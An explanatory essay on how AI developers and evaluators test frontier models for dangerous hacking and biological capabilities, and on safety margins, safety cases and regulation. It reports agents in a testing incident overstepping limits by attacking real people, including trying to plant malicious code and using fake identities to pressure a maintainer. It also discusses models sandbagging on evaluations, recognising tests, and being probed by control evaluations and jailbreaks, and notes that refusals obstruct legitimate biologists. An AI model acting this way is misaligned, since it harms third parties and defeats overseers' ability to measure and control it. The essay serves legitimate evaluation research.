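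Outside evaluators sometimes don't get access to a model at all. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share other new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished its own voluntary testing framework. If an evaluator publishes no finding of danger, readers need to know whether it had access to the model.

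Evaluators may also have to stop testing because the tests have become dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models that had open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

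AISI discovered this on 28 July. It ended all the runs within about an hour, stopped related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It also paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work. Anthropic also suspended some of its hacking evaluations that summer.

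Companies kept releasing new models during these pauses. AISI still did some work, and its director told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. But its pause made some of the most informative tests unavailable for about two months.

The new precautions could also make false negatives more likely. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. It now requires staff to justify each use, and is building controls that block some connections. If the controls block something a model needs, the model may fail a task it could do outside the test. AISI says it wants to keep the tests realistic, but it will have to check that the restrictions haven't made the tasks impossible.

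A longer period of access would help with some of these problems. In November 2026, four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, began assessments inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors who are already inside the company may learn about a dangerous ability sooner, even though examining these areas isn't the same as testing what a model can do.

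### Gains after release

People can learn to get much more out of a model after its release, even if its parameters stay the same. A descendant of GPT-3 could have solved most of the MultiArith problems when customers first used it, if they had known to ask it to think step by step.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to compare many such improvements by estimating how much more computing in training would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques they reviewed matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from published benchmark results rather than new experiments, and a technique that helps a lot on one task may do nothing for another.

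METR measured the effect on agents in 2024. According to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), it found that differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than differences between model versions. Newer models can still gain a lot from a change of set-up. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by turning on two settings.

New tests can also reveal abilities that a released model may have had all along. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AISI's Zero Energy results came out about three months later. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The two successful models serve as positive controls for GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, because they show that it was possible to break into the network.

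The models succeeded under favourable conditions. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that their hacking safeguards were off, so the results don't show what ordinary customers could do. The network also had no human defenders, and Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

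Safeguards can also weaken with time. A test with safeguards on may show that customers can't get dangerous help today, but someone may later find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method of finding jailbreaks that work on many requests, even against the best-defended systems. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can block the new prompts.

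Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can remove refusals and train the model on whatever they like, so the developer has to anticipate these changes before release. Evidence is mixed on how well the effects of removing dangerous training data would withstand them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text. But in October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of text, was effective but might not survive fine-tuning.

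### How large should the safety margin be?

Since models improve between tests, a developer can't wait until a model reaches a dangerous level of capability to strengthen safeguards. The developer has to strengthen them at some lower level, leaving a safety margin that covers any progress that could happen before the next test and any ability the last test failed to bring out.

Early policies timed tests partly by how much computing went into training a model. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and also every three months. In 2024, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AISI, gave training compute as one way to choose which systems to test.

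Training compute is easy for a developer to count, but it can miss large gains in capability. If a new scaffold improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, it could take the model past the next fourfold step, where a new test is due, without any further training. This is a good reason to also limit the time between tests, as Anthropic's policy did.

OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company isolates models during research, then tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour when staff start to use them. This approach deals with the period before release better than a rule that applies only to public launches. But it can't catch improvements made after the last review, so models still need regular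 retesting.

These rules may change again soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds.

The right margin depends on how fast models improve. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that the best models could do was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. If the length of task doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of:

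2^(t/d)

The November estimate implies growth of 30% over three months and 68% over six months, while the February estimate implies 56% and 142%.

Suppose a developer thinks a model would become dangerous once it could do ten-hour hacking tasks, and it tests every three months. It would need to act when a model could do 7.7-hour tasks under the November estimate of progress, or 6.4-hour tasks under the February estimate. If it relied on the November estimate but progress matched the February one, its next model could reach 12 hours before the next test.

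Even the faster estimate may be too slow. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI didn't know whether this would continue. The estimates also come from tests with a small token budget, which understates what the models can do. Progress can also be uneven, so a developer that sets its margin from the average rate of improvement will have too little protection against a sudden jump.

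### How soon would anyone notice?

A regular schedule helps only if the tests can detect the danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* gives a formula for this. The paper places danger on a single scale. Let y* be the threshold, y the model's real level, and r(u) the sensitivity of the available tests at level u. If the model has crossed the threshold, the chance that a round of testing reveals this is:

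P(noticed) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the model's real level. If the model is only just past the threshold, the integral is close to zero, so evaluators will almost certainly miss the crossing. If they have no tests for the levels just above the threshold, they can't detect the crossing until the model is past that gap.

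To see how this affects the schedule, suppose that danger rises by one unit a month. This table gives the chance that a single round of testing notices the crossing, for two constant levels of sensitivity:

| Time since crossing | Sensitivity of 0.5 per unit | Sensitivity of 0.1 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 10% |
| 3 months | 78% | 26% |
| 6 months | 95% | 45% |

If a model crosses the threshold just after a test, a developer that tests every six months won't have another chance to detect this for six months. Testing every three months would give the developer a 78% chance of detecting it three months sooner with the more sensitive tests, but only 26% with the less sensitive ones. Running the less sensitive tests more often may not help much, because they may keep missing the crossing for the same reason.

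*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* recommends dividing testing effort between tests close to what models can already do and tests for more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how far a model could get past a threshold before anyone noticed. The paper also warns that competition between AI companies can leave too little money for testing or stop companies from acting on the results.

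The formula makes some large simplifications. It puts all dangers on one scale, but an AI model may be good at hacking and poor at biology. It also assumes that tests never overstate a model's danger, although cheating can make them do so. The biggest problem is the sensitivity r, which is usually difficult to estimate, according to the paper. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing testing schedules than for predicting when a particular danger would be found.

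### Old models in new papers

Academic papers can make old negative results look current. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 of these papers, they used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the models tested with the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

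The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. At that pace, 10.45 points is about a year of progress. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than this suggests. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available said when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months at the same pace. The estimated dates may therefore account for some of the larger figure, although researchers who report their dates may also be more careful to use recent models.

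The way papers report their results makes the problem worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of papers on models that can reason before answering report anywhere in the full text whether reasoning was on. A policymaker could easily read that "AI" fails at some laboratory task without learning that the researchers used a cheap, old model with reasoning turned off.

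Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many of the conclusions are wrong. They propose that authors report the exact model version, the date of the test and the settings, which would at least let readers judge whether a failure is still relevant.

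## What do developers and regulators do when they cannot show absence?

Companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can settle all these doubts. For years they mostly argued that their models weren't capable enough to do serious harm, which is known as the inability argument. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes this as safety through incompetence.

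*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, sets out the full argument as it applies to hacking. The argument is part of a safety case, a method that Britain formally introduced for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

### The inability argument, step by step

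The template starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim.

The developer first describes the harm as a set of scenarios, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no expertise in hacking uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the next skill level, "cybersecurity apprentice". It concentrates on the easiest attacks, assuming that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This assumption is doubtful, since a model that is useless to a novice might still help an expert.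 Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them after release and withdraw the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues admit that the harm might come too quickly for this, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The developer then chooses proxy tasks. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. One possible flaw is that a company might choose tasks its model does badly on, so outsiders should check the choice.

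To get results, the developer may then test the model alone, with occasional hints, or in the hands of volunteers. Testing with volunteers alone isn't enough, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

Finally, the developer argues that its elicitation was adequate. According to the template, it could fail because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model was sandbagging. How hard they need to try depends on the attacker. If the attacker is sophisticated, they should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning on practice tasks until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further work brings little gain. Independent reviewers should then read the transcripts. But a state might have a secret database of software weaknesses, which would be better training data than anything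 the testers have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the capability threshold conservatively to allow for this.

The template assumes some links in the argument without evidence, including that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important ways elicitation can fail. It also treats every claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities in future. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the four steps, and the steps are independent, it should be only 81% sure that the whole argument holds. The other 19% is the chance that the argument fails, in which case the model might be safe or dangerous.

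### Why confidence should fall near a threshold

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes its template as a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. The institute says confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold, because evaluators become less sure that the tests capture what the model can do, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model isn't sandbagging.

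A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60%, and that better elicitation would raise a model's score by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the chance that a model's true ability is over the threshold depends on its measured score as follows:

| Measured score | Gain needed to reach 60% | Chance that the true score is at least 60% |
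|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 points | 0.1% |
| 40% | 20 points | 16% |
| 50% | 10 points | 50% |

The testers did equally good work in all three cases. The figure for the weakest model is probably too optimistic, because gains can be very large, as they were with step-by-step prompting.

For more capable systems, the institute expects developers to argue that safeguards prevent misuse. It points out that these arguments will usually still need a claim that the model lacks some ability, such as the ability to cause harm intentionally.

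### Ten assumptions to declare

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. They list three assumptions about existing models and seven about forecasting future ones. The forecasts rely on precursor capabilities, which are less dangerous abilities that developers expect to appear first.

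| Models | Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm | Possibly for human misuse, but much harder for AI acting alone |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one | Possibly for misuse, unclear for AI acting alone |
| Existing | Elicitation was adequate | Possibly for misuse, unclear for AI acting alone |
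| Future | Evaluators have considered the threats from the next models | Not yet for misuse, not feasible for AI acting alone |
| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Future | Dangerous capabilities can't appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Future | Elicitation of the precursors was adequate | Same difficulties as for existing models |
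| Future | The precursors appear early enough to give warning | Not robustly |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that improves capabilities | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Future | Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Not yet, since no track record exists |

Barnett and Thiergart would still run evaluations when the assumptions are doubtful, because the results are informative, but they wouldn't let anyone use those results to argue that a system is safe. They also say that regulation could forbid developers to continue high-risk development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They acknowledge that developers can't currently justify several of these assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to halt high-risk development now, whatever the test results.

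### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

In Transformer's article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. For biology, at least, developers soon began to say that they could no longer make them with confidence:

| Date | Model | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applied stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
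| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as "High" for biology and chemistry as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as "High" for hacking as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking capability |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI concluded that the model was "Critical" for hacking |

In the first four of these decisions, the developer had not shown that the model was over the threshold. Earlier, the developer could have kept its ordinary safeguards if it failed to find the capability, but now it strengthened them unless it had good evidence that the capability was absent.

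A weak test helps a developer who is making an inability argument, because it makes the model look safe. Under a precautionary rule, the same test hurts the developer, who cannot rule the danger out and so must keep expensive safeguards. But once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out exactly what the model can do.

The uncertainty about Astra lasted only 25 days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of the model's checkpoints among the restrictions that followed.

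A developer that stops arguing that its model lacks the capabilities for one threshold usually argues that it lacks those for the next. When Anthropic strengthened the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it said it had ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

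Both statements could be true, since helping a skilled team follow a known method is different from helping it invent a new weapon. But the second is hard to support with tests. No model is known to be able to help invent a new weapon, so testers have no positive control, and nobody can safely build such a weapon to check whether a design works. Anthropic also admits that Mythos 5 significantly helps capable teams, which puts the model closer to the threshold, where an inability argument is weakest. Anthropic's judgment may be right, but it deserves less confidence than a finding that a model can't help a novice grow cells.

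### Safeguards have to be tested too

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of more dangerous systems could argue that their safeguards work, or that the system won't use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. Both arguments need new tests. In a control evaluation, for instance, evaluators assume the model is trying to defeat its safeguards. Human testers, often with help from AI, think of strategies it might use and check whether it can carry them out.

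This runs into the same difficulty as testing for a capability, because a series of failed attacks doesn't prove that the safeguards will hold.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it helps to test safeguards separately. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs classifiers that block dangerous conversations. With the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request in that test. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so testing only those versions would have missed the problem.

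### The newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models are Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra is High for AI self-improvement.

A High rating for biology implies that OpenAI doesn't think the models have reached Critical. According to thezvi, the models did slightly worse than earlier ones on the tests for High and made small net progress on the tests for Critical. He doubts they deserve a Critical rating but isn't confident of this, and he mentions sandbagging as a worry.

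OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. That weakens the evidence from its flat biology scores, because a model that recognises more tests has more opportunities to deliberately underperform, or sandbag. SecureBio provided some reassurance by testing a version without biological safeguards and finding mixed changes rather than a distinct jump in ability. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a jump, but Taylor and colleagues found that a model can still sandbag after its refusals are removed.

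OpenAI is also trying new kinds of test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one, Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. However, 21 results are too few to detect anything except a large improvement.

For another recent model, OpenAI adjusted a score to allow for refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biologists, has the same parameters as Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the results of a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons:

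| Model | Refused | Score with refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

OpenAI did no further training for GPT-Rosalind-6, so the 15-point gap comes from refusals, not a difference in knowledge. Even the 78.3% score was just under OpenAI's indicative level of 80% for High capability. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a right answer, which raised the score to 85.0%. This is a sensible precaution because it assumes the worst about refusals, but it doesn't correct for a poor prompt or deliberately wrong answers.

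Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google says that Neon has the same level of protection against severe misuse as Gemini 4 Carbon, another model in the family. This claim is about safeguards and doesn't show that Neon lacks dangerous capabilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the model Neon replaced, has separate sections on elicitation and on deliberate underperformance in the tests for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level, so its decisions don't depend entirely on showing that the model is below one.

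### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). METR notes that signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the Code defines as one that goes beyond best practice.

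The Code applies the same standard to elicitation. Signatories must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of sandbagging, for example by adjusting the computing budget, scaffold and tools, or by fine-tuning the model. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and test it with tools like those it will have in real use. Because the standard concerns how thoroughly developers look for a capability, they can meet it without proving that the capability is absent. The standard will rise as elicitation methods improve.

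California's SB 53 relies more on what companies choose to promise. Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, so a company with a vague framework may face little risk of a fine.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. One criterion was whether the company justified its elicitation methods as thorough enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90% on this, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, but five companies scored zero. On another criterion, explaining how later fine-tuning or better scaffolds could change the results, seven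 companies scored 10% or less.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. OpenAI's 90% doesn't mean its tests bring out 90% of a model's abilities, and a company with a poor document might test its models well.

The companies did even worse at showing that their safeguards against misuse were good enough for their own thresholds, and none scored above 25%. This matters more as developers stop relying on inability arguments, because the case for release then depends mostly on the safeguards.

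Anthropic has also changed what it does if its safeguards aren't good enough. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, it promised to pause training of more capable models, though it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already created the same danger without equivalent protection. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on roadmaps for future safety work and reports about the risks. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is safe, it may therefore report the danger rather than pause.

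### Who should have to prove what?

Barnett and Thiergart put the burden of proof on developers, as safety cases do in other dangerous industries. Developers know the most about their models, control outsiders' access to them and profit from releasing them, while much of the harm from a missed capability would fall on other people. If regulators had to prove danger before acting, a company could benefit from testing its models badly.

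The main objection to requiring proof of absence is that nobody could provide it, since nobody can test every feasible set-up. Even a numerical limit can be very demanding. In other industries, equipment with the highest safety rating may fail at most 0.01% of the times it is needed. Showing that a model's success rate at a dangerous task is within the same limit would take about 30,000 failed attempts in a row for each set-up.

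Precautions also have drawbacks. Refusals and access controls get in the way of legitimate biologists, which is part of the reason OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6. Only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it, so other scientists have to use a model that refuses more of their questions. Halting development would have far greater drawbacks, since it would delay useful systems as well as dangerous ones.

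Developers and regulators don't have to choose between proof of danger and proof of safety, though. Let p be the probability that a model has the capability, H the expected harm if it does and the developer releases it without protection, r the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if:

p × r × H > C

Suppose an inconclusive test leaves a 15% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and safeguards would prevent 80% of the resulting harm. The safeguards are worthwhile if the harm would be more than about eight times their cost. If a halt would prevent all of the harm but cost 50 times as much as the safeguards, choosing the halt instead makes sense only if the harm would be more than about 1,600 times the safeguards' cost. The same test result can therefore justify safeguards without justifying a halt, though it might justify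 a halt if the capability could lead to a catastrophe that kills millions of people.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that capability thresholds are the wrong basis for these decisions. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and write mainly about military uses of AI. They think society should decide how much risk to accept before engineers try to show that a system meets that limit. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. They argue that AI companies have instead taken over both setting the acceptable level of risk and measuring the risk.

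They also object to testing a model without a specific use in mind. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type, not vehicles in general. Likewise, a score on general puzzles doesn't show whether a model is safe to use for choosing military targets. Their objection is convincing for that kind of use.

Assessing a model in a particular application works less well for deliberate misuse. A terrorist won't keep to that application, so a regulator still has to ask what the model could help him do. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and that safety engineering deals with something else. Even if they are right, the regulator still has to decide whether to allow the release. If a parliament set a limit on expected deaths, someone would have to estimate how much the model adds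 to the risk, partly from tests of its capabilities. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical limits in their template because they didn't think anyone could yet reliably connect test results to such limits.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about who sets the limits is better supported. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. A developer that decides for itself what counts as severe can change the threshold as well as the test.
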